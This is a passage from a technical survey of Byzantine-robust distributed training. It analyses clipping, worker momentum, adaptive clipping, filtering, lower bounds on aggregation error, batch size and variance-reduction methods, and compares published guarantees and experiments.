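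Repeating the steps does not always help. In the example, further passes give 1.31 and 1.35, and the result settles at 1.375, with an error of 0.24. This limit is the output of Huber aggregation with the same τ, because each pass is a gradient step on the sum of Huber losses. The first pass had a smaller error only because the initial guess happened to be good. From a guess of 10, the rule would need 37 passes to come within 0.5 of any honest value.

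### What the guarantee covers

Karimireddy and colleagues prove their guarantee for δ ≤ 0.1. After l passes, the expected squared distance to the honest average is at most

(9.7δ)ˡ · 3B² + 4,000 · δρ²,

where B² bounds the expected squared error of the first guess and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. At δ = 0.1, the first term shrinks by only 3% per pass. If B² ≤ ρ², a single pass is enough to meet their (δmax, c) criterion. A limit of 0.15 also appears in the proof, but it applies to a subgroup of workers in an intermediate step.

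The proof covers a modified procedure in which the server randomly splits the workers, runs the rule on two thirds of them to get a good guess, and makes one last pass on the remaining third. The split keeps the guess independent of the honest vectors in the last pass. Karimireddy and colleagues call the split a technicality and expect the rule without it to behave similarly. But in practice the guess is the previous output, and when workers send momentum, that output and the new vectors come largely from the same past gradients, so they are far from independent.

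The clipping radius τ is harder to justify. For δ = 0.1 and B = ρ, the proof sets τ to about 10.5ρ, which lets attackers shift the output by about ρ in a single pass. Setting τ this way also requires knowing ρ and B in advance, which Farhadkhani and colleagues object to.

Attackers can also exploit a fixed radius τ to hold the guess away from the honest vectors. Suppose all honest workers send the same vector x, and in every round the f attackers send vectors at distance τ from the current guess, always in the same direction. The attackers push the guess by fτ/n per round, and the honest workers pull it back in proportion to its distance from x. The guess stops moving when it is fτ/(n − f) away from x. With 25 workers, f = 5 and τ = 100, that distance is 25, even though the honest workers agree perfectly. To avoid this, the server must reduce τ as the honest vectors become more alike.

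### How worker momentum helps

With worker momentum, honest worker i sends

mᵢ,ₜ = β · mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gᵢ,ₜ,

where gᵢ,ₜ is its stochastic gradient in round t and β is between 0 and 1. The server applies its aggregation rule to these vectors. Ordinary server momentum, by contrast, averages the outputs of the rule over time, which leaves the honest vectors as spread out as before when the rule compares them.

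With β = 0.99, each worker averages over roughly its last 100 gradients. If the noise is independent from round to round, this eventually divides its variance by (1 + β)/(1 − β) = 199, which reduces the standard deviation to 7% of its original value. Averaging does not shrink a steady bias, so a bias equal to a quarter of the original standard deviation is 3.5 times the new one, and a robust rule can reject it.

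The attackers can respond by making their bias about 14 times smaller, but this also reduces the damage per round by the same factor. Momentum therefore reduces the bias they can hide, without identifying any attacker.

Worker momentum includes gradients computed on older models, so the running average lags behind the true gradient when the model moves quickly. A higher momentum coefficient β reduces the spread between honest workers but increases the lag, so it requires a smaller learning rate.

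### Convergence with momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence for any rule that meets the (δmax, c) criterion, as long as δ ≤ δmax. They assume that the workers' data are i.i.d., that the gradient of Q changes at a rate of at most L, that the noise has bounded variance, and that the set of Byzantine workers is fixed. The learning rate γ falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, and 1 − β = 8Lγ after the first round. Averaged over the T rounds, E‖∇Q‖² is then of order

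√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + cδ) ),

leaving out L and the initial loss. The whole bound goes to zero as T grows, although the Byzantine workers never leave. More workers reduce 1/n but not cδ, so the attack slows training by an amount that depends on the rule.

Under this bound, training takes about 1 + cδn times as many rounds as it would without attackers. For 25 workers and f = 2, this factor is 2.2 for the trimmed mean and about 8,000 for centered clipping, because centered clipping's constant is loose. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer centered clipping. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a faster rate for momentum-based variance reduction, which a later section covers.

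Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a similar result for every (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule and any f < n/2. The server returns a randomly chosen model from the T rounds, and its expected squared gradient norm is of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f)) ).

Their proof tracks two quantities, the spread of the honest momentum vectors around their average and the distance from that average to the true gradient. As β approaches 1, the spread falls and the distance rises. Setting β = √(1 − 24γL) keeps both small. Their criterion holds for any input vectors, so the proof does not require the honest momentum vectors to be independent.

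The factor λ²(n − f) can be large. For 25 workers and f = 5, it is 5 for Brute and about 82 for the geometric median, compared with 0.05 for 1/(n − f). For the geometric median, Krum and the coordinate-wise median, the bound gets worse as honest workers join, partly because λ measures error relative to the diameter of the honest vectors.

Farhadkhani and colleagues credit El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with the first paper on using worker momentum against Byzantine workers, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). It reported experiments in which momentum helped several rules resist the two attacks described above, but did not explain this theoretically.

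### Experiments with momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, with 25 workers and batches of 32 images. They tested momentum values of β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99 against four attacks. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost considerable accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and with it centered clipping came close to the accuracy of training without an attack.

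It is unclear how many of the 25 workers were Byzantine. The main text gives 11 for inner product manipulation and 5 for the other attacks, while the appendix gives 11 for all attacks. The appendix also gives z ≈ 1.06 for the A Little Is Enough attack, which fits 11 attackers, whereas 5 would give about 0.25. Both 5 and 11 exceed the two attackers that the guarantee for centered clipping allows among 25 workers.

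Another concern is that the default radius, τ = 100, may be too large to clip anything. If every honest vector lies well within 100 of the guess, an attack vector that resembles them does too, and the rule becomes the plain average. In the inner product test, 11 attackers sent −0.1 times the honest average, so the plain average would still point in the right direction, at 52% of the correct length. Karimireddy and colleagues found that accuracy changed little when they set τ to 0.1, 10 or 1,000, and they present this as evidence of stability, but the result at 1,000 may reflect averaging more than clipping.

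Farhadkhani and colleagues ran a larger comparison of more than 1,500 experiments, each repeated five times. In the main tests, five workers were Byzantine, out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10. With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.99, the resilient averaging rules reached similar accuracy under all four attacks to training without an attack. Without momentum (β = 0), the A Little Is Enough attack could seriously reduce their accuracy.

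Momentum alone did not ensure robustness. Comparative gradient elimination, which selects vectors by their norms, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with β = 0 and β = 0.99. With β = 0.99, centered clipping resisted the A Little Is Enough attack much better, but its accuracy dropped sharply under label flipping. It could perform well at other settings, such as β = 0.9.

These runs also clipped gradient norms to 2 on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10, which gave them an additional defence. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) argue that robust training succeeded partly because of such clipping in several papers, including the one that reports these runs.

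### Clipping with an adaptive threshold

Allouah and colleagues study clipping as a step before another aggregation rule. The server shortens every vector whose norm exceeds a threshold C, measuring length from zero instead of from a guess. They prove that clipping with a fixed C does not preserve the other rule's (f, κ)-robustness. If all honest workers send the same vector and it is longer than C, the server shortens it and gets the wrong answer, even though the honest vectors have zero variance.

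Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), sets C from the received vectors:

1. Sort the vectors by norm.
2. Let k be 2f(n − f)/n, rounded down.
3. Shorten the k longest vectors to the norm of the next longest, then apply the usual rule.

In the seven-number example, k is 2, so ARC replaces both values of 10 with 1.6. Even the plain average of the seven is then 1.27. If the attackers sent −1.6 instead, ARC would change nothing, because the norm is also 1.6, so the server still needs a robust rule after clipping.

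ARC raises a rule's robustness coefficient by at most 2f/(n − 2f). This is twice the smallest coefficient any rule can have, so the new bound is at most three times the old one. But in the experiments, ARC often helped a great deal. The next table takes the best accuracy reached under each of five attacks on CIFAR-10 and shows the lowest of the five, with one Byzantine worker among 17 and nearest-neighbour mixing before each rule.

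| Rule | Moderate data differences | With ARC | Large data differences | With ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |

Averaging without an attacker reached 76.5% and 70% accuracy. On MNIST, with ten honest workers holding extremely different data, one attacker reduced the accuracy of both rules to about 15%, while ARC kept it above 85%. No fixed clipping threshold was as reliable as ARC. With 15 workers and very different data, a threshold of C = 2 worked best against three attackers, but its accuracy fell below 50% against four.

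Allouah and colleagues explain the gains by proving that, with ARC, the output is never longer than the longest honest gradient. If the honest gradients are small at the start of training, attackers cannot force a huge step. The experiments support this explanation, since ARC's advantage disappeared and accuracy fell to about 10% when the researchers multiplied the initial parameters by five.

The convergence theorem built on this property improves on the usual lower bound only when the Byzantine fraction is within about 0.16% of the largest fraction any method can tolerate. Even under the best conditions, that range is narrower than one worker's share of the total, 1/n, unless n is above 1,280.

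### Scoring and expelling workers

A server that keeps records can also try to identify the attackers. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018) did this for convex losses in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their analysis relies on honest workers' errors largely cancelling over many rounds, while a harmful bias accumulates. Safeguard, by Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian and colleagues (2021), extends the approach to non-convex losses. It can guarantee convergence to a local minimum, whereas the momentum theorems above allow training to end at a saddle point.

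Karimireddy and colleagues raise several objections to Safeguard. Its theory assumes that gradient noise never exceeds a fixed size. Permanent expulsion is risky because the server may remove an honest worker. The alternative, clearing the list of suspects at regular intervals, adds settings that the server must tune. The published experiments used different settings for different attacks, but a real attacker can change tactics after the server has chosen its settings.

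Safeguard also uses the previous round's information to filter the current one, so a worker that has behaved well can get one bad vector through. In a CIFAR-10 test with ten workers, four of them Byzantine, the attackers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. Safeguard removed them too late to prevent the damage, and training did not recover, whether the attack started in round 1 or round 2,000. Centered clipping without momentum survived the attack because, with τ = 100, each vector could move the output by at most 10. Limiting the size of every vector before using it would fix this weakness in Safeguard, and the server could still expel workers based on their records.

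Other methods give each worker a reputation score and reduce the weight of those with poor scores. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, these methods are mostly heuristic and depend on workers reporting correct statistics about themselves.

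## The smallest error any method can guarantee

Worker momentum avoids the limit on memoryless rules because it uses each worker's history. Other limits hold no matter how much the server stores or computes. Their proofs usually reuse the argument for why honest workers must be a majority, in which the server receives the same messages in two situations that have different correct answers. When fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the unavoidable error depends on how much honest workers can plausibly differ.

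### The floor on κ

*Fixing by Mixing* proves that no rule has a robustness coefficient κ below f/(n − 2f), where n is the number of workers and f is the number that may be Byzantine. κ limits a rule's squared error to κ times the variance of the honest workers' values. Suppose seven workers send 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two of them are Byzantine. If the Byzantine workers are the two that sent 1, the honest values are all 0 and have no variance, so the rule must output 0. If they are instead two of the workers that sent 0, the honest values have mean 2/5 and variance 6/25. The rule receives the same inputs in both cases, so it still outputs 0, and its squared error is 4/25. κ must therefore be at least (4/25)/(6/25) = 2/3, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 7 and f = 2.

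- If the five workers who sent 0 are honest, the honest variance is zero. A rule with a finite κ must then return exactly 0.
- If both workers who sent 1 are honest, along with three who sent 0, the honest mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.24. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is 0.16, or 0.67 times the variance.

When the inputs are n − f zeros and f ones, the honest inputs in the second situation have mean f/(n − f) and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared error by this variance gives f/(n − 2f). The trimmed mean has exactly this coefficient, so the lower bound cannot be raised.

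The lower bound comes partly from the definition of κ, which requires zero error whenever the honest workers agree. Without that requirement, a server could return 0.2 and be wrong by 0.2 in both situations. Its squared error would be 0.04, a quarter of the previous value, and no method can guarantee a smaller error across both.

### Different data leave a permanent error

The same example applies to training a model with one parameter, θ. Five workers have the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and two have the loss (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. If those two are Byzantine, the average honest loss is lowest at θ = 0. If they are honest and two of the other five are Byzantine, it is lowest at θ = 0.4. Whatever θ the server chooses, the squared gradient of the average honest loss is at least 0.04 in one of these situations.

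Extra rounds don't lower this error, because they only give the server more information about the same seven losses. Momentum, larger batches and perfect records don't lower it either. The attackers follow the protocol on invented data, so the server can't identify them from their behaviour. Extra rounds do reduce the error from gradient noise, because independent errors cancel over many rounds.

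If G² bounds the gradient dissimilarity, no method can guarantee a squared gradient norm below ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G². Gradient descent with the trimmed mean guarantees a value of at most κG² in the long run, which is four times this lower bound.

### The breakdown point can fall below one half

A fixed bound G² on the dissimilarity fails even for simple problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example of linear regression with two honest workers, whose gradients are θ and 0. Their squared distance from the average is θ²/4, which grows without limit. The paper therefore lets the dissimilarity grow with the gradient of the average honest loss Q:

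average of ‖∇Qᵢ − ∇Q‖² over honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖∇Q‖².

In the regression example, G = 0 and B = 1 are enough.

For smooth, strongly convex losses with G > 0, Allouah and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee a finite error only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Below this breakdown point, the loss can still exceed its minimum by at least (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G², where μ is the strong convexity constant.

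The proof uses three groups of workers. The first group of f has steep losses that are lowest at a distant point z, and the second group of f has equally steep losses that are lowest at 0. The other n − 2f workers have nearly flat losses, also lowest at 0. The server doesn't know which steep group is Byzantine. The nearly flat losses hardly affect the best model, so it is close to z if the first group is honest and exactly 0 otherwise.

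The constant B limits how flat the majority's losses can be relative to the steep ones. Once B² reaches (n − 2f)/f, this limit disappears, and z can be arbitrarily far away. With ten workers and f = 3, this happens at B² = 4/3.

The upper bound extends the earlier one for exact gradients to B > 0. Allouah and colleagues prove that with the same learning rate of 1/L and κB² < 1, the average of ‖∇Q‖² over T rounds is at most

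[κG² + 2L(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/T] / (1 − κB²).

They knew of no rule whose κ was exactly f/(n − 2f), so they concluded that existing rules reach the best order of error but not the full breakdown point. The trimmed mean's exact coefficient is f/(n − 2f). Substituting it into the condition κB² < 1 gives f/n < 1/(2 + B²), so the trimmed mean does reach the full breakdown point. The next table applies the bounds to 25 workers with f = 5.

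| B² | Breakdown point | Lower bound on ‖∇Q‖² | Long-run guarantee with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.08G² | 0.33G² |
| 1 | 33% | 0.13G² | 0.50G² |
| 2 | 25% | 0.25G² | 1.00G² |
| 3 | 20% | No finite error possible | None |

Differences between workers' data may also slow training. At B² = 2, the factor 1 − κB² is ⅓, so the bound on the number of rounds triples. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether any method can avoid this slowdown.

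B is hard to know for a real problem. For convex local losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 is large enough, where L_max limits how fast any honest worker's gradient changes. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine (f = 5), the guarantee based on this value requires L_max/μ to be below 2, which few practical problems satisfy. With one Byzantine worker, the limit is 12. The true B may be smaller, so training can succeed outside these limits.

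Allouah and colleagues also looked for the breakdown point experimentally. They trained logistic regression on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed the sign of their gradients. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians, each after nearest-neighbour mixing. All four consistently failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2. But the theorem covers every possible method, and the experiment shows only that these four failed, perhaps because of shared weaknesses.

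### Bounds that depend on the aggregation rule

A rule with κ larger than order f/n cannot reach the error floor of order f/n. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that differences between workers' data cause an unavoidable error of order κG²/(1 − κB²) for SGD with (f, κ)-robust rules, with or without worker momentum. Without momentum, gradient noise adds another unavoidable error of order κσ²/(1 − κB²). Momentum removes this second error in the long run.

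This result must mean that nobody can prove a better guarantee from κ alone. It cannot apply to every (f, κ)-robust rule, because the trimmed mean also meets the definition for any κ above its own. The difference matters most when few workers are Byzantine. With one Byzantine worker among 1,001, the median has κ = 1, so its guarantee is of order G² when B = 0 and disappears at B = 1. The trimmed mean has κ = 0.001, and its guarantee hardly changes between those two values of B.

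### With i.i.d. data, more samples reduce the error

If honest workers draw their data from the same distribution, their gradients differ only by chance. Yin and colleagues prove that with N samples per worker, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

δ/√N + √(d/(nN)).

The lower bound holds even for estimating the mean of a normal distribution, and even if the workers send all their data to the server.

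To see where the attack term, δ/√N, comes from, suppose the samples are single numbers with standard deviation σ and a mean of either 0 or *a*. A worker's average then follows a bell curve of width σ/√N around 0 or *a*. If the mean is 0, the attackers send values that would be more common if the mean were *a*, and vice versa. They can make the two situations look identical as long as the curves aren't too far apart.

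When 20% of the workers are Byzantine, the attackers can hide a difference of 0.64σ/√N between the two means. Every method therefore has an error of at least half that, 0.32σ/√N, for one of the two means. With many workers, the median's error is no larger than this, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error in this example. When the Byzantine fraction δ is small, the unavoidable error is proportional to δ.

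In their proof, Yin and colleagues assume that each worker is Byzantine independently with probability δ, instead of fixing the number of attackers. They expect the result to hold for a fixed number too.

For strongly convex losses and a fixed number of parameters, the earlier guarantee for the trimmed mean matches this bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. The median's guarantee also matches it if each worker has at least about as many samples as there are workers.

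### The cost of many parameters

Zhu and colleagues study the effect of dimension under a weaker assumption. Let s² be the largest variance of a single sample's gradient in any direction. If the noise is spread evenly over d coordinates, the total variance σ² is ds². Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, assume only that s² is finite and prove a lower bound of order

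s · √(δ/N + d/(nN)).

The attack term is now proportional to √δ instead of δ, because the noise can include rare, very large values. Suppose that each sample's gradient is s√(N/δ) with probability δ/N and 0 otherwise. Its variance is about s² and its mean is s√(δ/N). About a fraction δ of the workers see one of these large values. If the true gradient is 0 instead, the Byzantine workers can imitate those workers, and the server can't distinguish the two cases. At δ = 4%, √δ is five times as large as δ.

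A coordinate-wise rule can make an error of order s√δ in every coordinate, so its error vector over all d coordinates can have length of order s√(δd). Zhu and colleagues cite earlier results showing that the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median have worst cases at least this bad. For the image classifier, with s = 0.01 and 20% of the workers Byzantine, s√δ is 0.0045 and s√(δd) is 5.8.

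That comparison exaggerates the possible gain because it leaves out sampling error. With 25 workers, the sampling error is about 2.6. The coordinate-wise error is about 6.3 once this is included, so the best possible method reduces the total error by a factor of only about 2.4. When d is much larger than n, this factor is √(f + 1), ignoring constants. Better dependence on dimension therefore matters most when there are many attackers, and hence many workers.

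### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

Filtering estimators avoid the extra factor of √d in the attack term by looking for directions in which the received vectors vary too much. A typical filter works as follows:

1. Compute the weighted average of the vectors, starting with equal weights, and find the direction v in which they vary most.
2. If the variance along v is below a threshold, return the average.
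3. Otherwise, score each vector by its squared distance from the average along v. Reduce each weight in proportion to the score, so that the highest-scoring vector gets zero weight, and repeat.

To shift the average by D, attackers with a fraction δ of the weight must place their vectors about D/δ away from the honest average. This adds a variance of about δ · (D/δ)² = D²/δ in that direction. So if the variance in every direction is of order s², D can be at most of order s√δ, whatever the dimension. When the variance is too high, Byzantine vectors cause most of the excess, so they lose more weight than honest ones.

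In the seven-number example, suppose the server accepts a variance of up to 0.18, twice the honest variance. If both attackers send 10, the variance is 16.1, and one pass of the filter removes both values, leaving a weighted average of 1.15, compared with the honest mean of 1.14. If both send 1.7, the variance is 0.13, so the filter returns the plain average, 1.30. Its error is 0.16, the same as the median's.

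The threshold is harder to set in practice. When a model has far more parameters than there are workers, noise in the honest gradients alone produces a large variance in some direction, about 67,000 times s² for the image classifier with 25 workers. The threshold must allow for this variance, so setting it requires a rough estimate of how noisy honest gradients are.

The filter needs only the inner products between the vectors, which the server can compute once in about n²d operations, as for Krum. Zhu and colleagues' estimate of about δn²d³ operations is therefore far too high when d is much larger than n. For the same classifier with 25 workers and f = 5, their estimate gives about 6 × 10²⁰ operations per round, or nearly a week at 10¹⁵ operations per second. They also mention faster filters that need only about nd operations, ignoring logarithmic factors.

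Zhu and colleagues' basic filter has a breakdown point of one half, but its proven sampling error contains an extra factor of √d. Averaging the workers in groups before filtering brings the proven error to within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. They have not determined the breakdown point of the grouped version, and they leave open whether an efficient estimator can achieve both the best error and the best breakdown point.

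In the main experiments, 20 of 100 clients were Byzantine, and the data were divided randomly. Filtering performed consistently well, while each older rule tested failed under at least one attack. The grouped version, which has the best theoretical guarantee, did worse than plain filtering.

These tests don't directly check the theory, because they split the parameters into blocks of 1,000 and filtered each block separately. With K blocks, the attack term can grow by a factor of √K. The tests also used a higher variance setting for one backdoor attack, which started from a trained model.

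### How many stochastic gradients training needs

In stochastic optimisation, honest workers draw new samples every round, so the question is how many gradients each must compute to bring the gradient norm down to a target ε. For strongly convex losses and i.i.d. data, the lower bound in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* is of order

σ²(δ² + 1/n)/ε².

The proof uses two quadratic losses with slightly different minima and random samples that make them hard to tell apart. The result holds even when the noise has tails as light as a normal distribution's. Replacing the number of gradients with N and solving for ε gives Yin and colleagues' bound for a fixed dimension, so the two results describe the same limit. With 25 workers and f = 5, the attack doubles the number of gradients needed.

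The error bound for the algorithm in the same paper depends on δ and n in the same way. When error is measured by the gradient norm, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, put this upper bound at L/μ times the lower bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

For non-convex losses, the earlier convergence bound for Karimireddy and colleagues' momentum method corresponds to about σ²(1/n + cδ)/ε⁴ gradients per worker. This bound assumes only that the noise has bounded variance, whereas the theory for Allen-Zhu and colleagues' Safeguard assumes that the noise itself is bounded.

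Shi and colleagues prove lower bounds for methods that use a robust aggregation rule. With their measure of robustness converted to κ, the number of gradients in the non-convex case is at least of order

L(Q(θ₀) − Q*) · [κσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/((n − f)ε⁴) + 1/ε²].

The target ε now measures error above the permanent floor, which is a gradient norm of order √κ · G in this setting. Karimireddy and colleagues' rate matches the bound's dependence on noise if κ is of order cδ. Shi and colleagues' variance-reduction method matches the whole bound up to logarithmic factors.

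They also claim matching bounds for strongly convex losses, but the bounds match only if L/μ is treated as a constant. Their upper bound on the permanent error is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(L/μ), and the noise terms in their gradient count are larger by a factor of (L/μ)^(3/2). When L/μ is 100, these factors are 10 and 1,000.

For strongly convex losses, Shi and colleagues' noise term contains κ where the bound in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* contains δ². With 25 workers, f = 5 and the smallest possible κ, Shi and colleagues' bound implies about 9.6 times as many gradients as without an attack, while the other implies twice as many. The bounds are compatible because Shi and colleagues allow noise with heavier tails, and because a method that tracks individual workers can use information that κ does not describe.

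The table leaves out constants and logarithms, except in the rows for κ and for different data.

| Setting | Lower bound | Closest method | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining n vectors once | κ ≥ f/(n − 2f) | Trimmed mean, exactly | f < n/2, and the server knows f |
| N i.i.d. samples per worker, light tails | Error of δ/√N + √(d/(nN)) | Trimmed mean, or median if N is at least about n; both for fixed d | Strongly convex loss; sub-exponential gradients for the trimmed mean, bounded skewness for the median |
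| N i.i.d. samples per worker, possibly heavy tails | Error of s√(δ/N + d/(nN)) | Filtering after averaging in groups | Strongly convex loss, known bound on s², small enough δ |
| New i.i.d. samples each round, strongly convex loss | σ²(δ² + 1/n)/ε² gradients per worker | *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, up to L/μ | Light-tailed noise |
| New samples each round, non-convex loss, rule with coefficient κ | L(Q(θ₀) − Q*) · [κσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/((n − f)ε⁴) + 1/ε²] gradients per worker | Shi and colleagues' variance-reduced method | Bounded noise variance and gradient dissimilarity |
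| Different data, exact gradients | ‖∇Q‖² of ¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G² | Gradient descent with the trimmed mean, within a factor of four | Smooth loss, f/n < 1/(2 + B²) |

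## Larger batches and variance reduction

Most of the error bounds so far contain σ², the variance of an honest stochastic gradient, because attackers can hide a bias only if honest noise could plausibly have caused it. Worker momentum reduces this noise by averaging over past rounds. Workers can also reduce it by using more samples in each round, or by correcting each gradient with another gradient of the same sample.

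### The best batch size on a fixed budget

Averaging over b samples divides the variance by b and the standard deviation by √b. To halve the bias that attackers can hide, workers must therefore compute four times as many gradients per round. If total computation is fixed, a batch b times larger allows 1/b as many rounds.

Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, looked for the best compromise with i.i.d. data. They fix M = Tbn(1 − δ), the number of gradients that honest workers compute in T rounds, and minimise Karimireddy and colleagues' convergence bound for worker momentum. With c the constant in the (δmax, c) criterion, the best batch size is

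b* = [ 3σ⁴M · cδ(1 + cδn) / (16L²(Q(θ₀) − Q*)² · n²(1 − δ)) ]^(1/3).

The optimal batch size grows with the noise, the computation budget and the fraction of Byzantine workers. With no Byzantine workers, the formula gives a batch size of zero, but Yang and colleagues warn against using tiny batches in practice, since they waste communication and leave processors idle.

With worker momentum, averaging 100 batches of one sample removes about as much noise as one batch of 100, so much of the bound depends only on M. The formula balances the two remaining terms, which depend on the batch size b. One comes from the first rounds, before the momentum has averaged many gradients, and falls as b grows. The other rises with b because the server takes fewer steps.

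To test the prediction, Yang and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes through the data, with eight workers and the A Little Is Enough attack. They tried batches of 32 to 1,024 images per worker. The table shows final test accuracy, with the best batch size in brackets.

| Rule | No attack, batch 32 | One attacker, batch 32 | One attacker, best batch | Three attackers, batch 32 | Three attackers, best batch |
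|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 91.1% | 55.8% | 85.7% (512) | 38.6% | 83.5% (1,024) |
| Geometric median | 92.0% | 83.8% | 89.7% (128) | 63.1% | 87.6% (256) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 92.3% | 86.5% | 89.2% (128) | 33.1% | 83.3% (512) |
| Centered clipping | 92.5% | 86.6% | 88.9% (128) | 72.8% | 87.5% (512) |

Without an attack, a batch size of 32 worked best for every rule. Going from one attacker to three doubled or quadrupled the best batch size, while the formula predicts a factor between 1.4 and 2.1 if c stays constant. Larger batches were also faster, with the 160 passes taking 2,007 seconds at a batch size of 32 and 309 seconds at 1,024.

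The tests probably exaggerate the need for large batches, because they used a momentum coefficient β of 0.9 for every batch size. In the theorem behind the formula, 1 − β is roughly proportional to the batch size, so small batches should have had much stronger momentum. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 eventually reduces the variance about as much as using a batch ten times larger. Yang and colleagues also chose the learning rate for each setting by its final test accuracy, which a server facing an unknown attack could not do.

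Large batches lower accuracy even without attackers. With centered clipping, accuracy fell from 92.5% with batches of 32 to 85.5% with batches of 1,024. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the aggregated momentum by its length, so that every step has the same length. With three attackers and the best batch size for each method, this raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.8 points under the A Little Is Enough attack. Under the Fall of Empires attack, it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 6.9 points with every rule except Krum, which stayed at 10%. Krum's theorem requires at least nine workers to tolerate three attackers, and this test had fewer.

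### Correcting a gradient with an older one

Suppose a worker holds N samples, and let qⱼ be the loss on sample j. The worker's own loss Qᵢ is the average of these N losses. An ordinary stochastic gradient ∇qⱼ(θ) is noisy because it depends on which sample the worker picks. Variance reduction subtracts the same sample's gradient at a reference model θ′ and adds back the average gradient there:

∇qⱼ(θ) − ∇qⱼ(θ′) + ∇Qᵢ(θ′).

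The expected value is still ∇Qᵢ(θ). If θ is close to θ′, the first two terms nearly cancel, whichever sample the worker picks.

For example, a worker might train a one-parameter model on two samples whose gradients are θ − 1 and 3θ + 3. Their average is zero at θ = −0.5, but the individual gradients are −1.5 and 1.5. At the reference θ′ = −0.4, the gradients are −1.4 and 1.8, and their average is 0.2. The corrected gradients at θ = −0.5 are then 0.1 and −0.1. As the reference approaches the minimum, this noise disappears without a larger batch.

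### Storing one gradient per sample

SAGA, an existing variance-reduction method, uses a different reference for each sample. Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, combined it with the geometric median and called the result Byrd-SAGA. Each honest worker begins by computing and storing the gradient of every sample it holds. In each later round:

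1. The worker picks a sample at random and computes its gradient at the current model.
2. It subtracts the stored gradient for that sample, adds the average of all its stored gradients, and sends the result.
3. It replaces the stored gradient with the new one and updates the average.
4. The server takes the geometric median of the received vectors and changes the model.

Wu and colleagues prove convergence for smooth, strongly convex losses and any f < n/2. If the server computes the geometric median exactly, the expected squared distance from the best model eventually falls to at most

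10K²G²/μ², where K = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ).

For ordinary SGD with the geometric median, the corresponding bound is 4K²(σ² + G²)/μ². Variance reduction therefore removes σ² but leaves the gradient dissimilarity G².

This error is zero if all honest workers hold the same dataset, but if they hold separate i.i.d. samples, their average gradients still differ by chance, and G² is about σ²/N. With 1,000 samples per worker, the bound is about 400 times lower than for ordinary SGD.

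However, the guaranteed convergence is far too slow to be useful, because the theorem limits the learning rate to μ/(4√5·N²KL²). With 1,000 samples per worker and 20 Byzantine workers among 70, halving the initial squared error could take about 41 million rounds, even in the easiest case, L = μ.

Wu and colleagues used much larger learning rates in their tests, which had 50 honest and 20 Byzantine workers. They trained logistic regression on IJCNN1, a classification dataset with 49,990 training samples. The variance of the honest messages was around 0.1 for SGD, 0.01 for SGD with batches of 50, and 0.001 for Byrd-SAGA. When every honest worker held the whole dataset, Byrd-SAGA's error vanished, but the error of both versions of SGD did not.

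They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on MNIST for 15,000 rounds. The next table shows its accuracy with the geometric median.

| Byzantine workers send | SGD | SGD, batches of 50 | Byrd-SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 92.3% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Honest average plus random noise | 92.5% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| −3 times the honest average | 0.03% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
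| −2.5 times the honest average | 26.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |

The last two attacks are almost the same, yet Byrd-SAGA performed worse than larger batches under one and better under the other. The results therefore don't establish which method is more robust. Byrd-SAGA used far less computation, about 12.5 passes through the data compared with 625 for batches of 50.

The memory needed to store a gradient for every sample is a serious obstacle. For the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters, a worker with 1,000 samples would have to store about 1.7 billion numbers, or 6.7 gigabytes at four bytes each. In logistic regression, the worker can store just one number per sample, because each sample's gradient, apart from any regularisation term, is a multiple of its feature vector.

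### Momentum without the lag

Karimireddy and colleagues also analyse momentum-based variance reduction (MVR), which corrects the lag in ordinary worker momentum. Honest worker i sends

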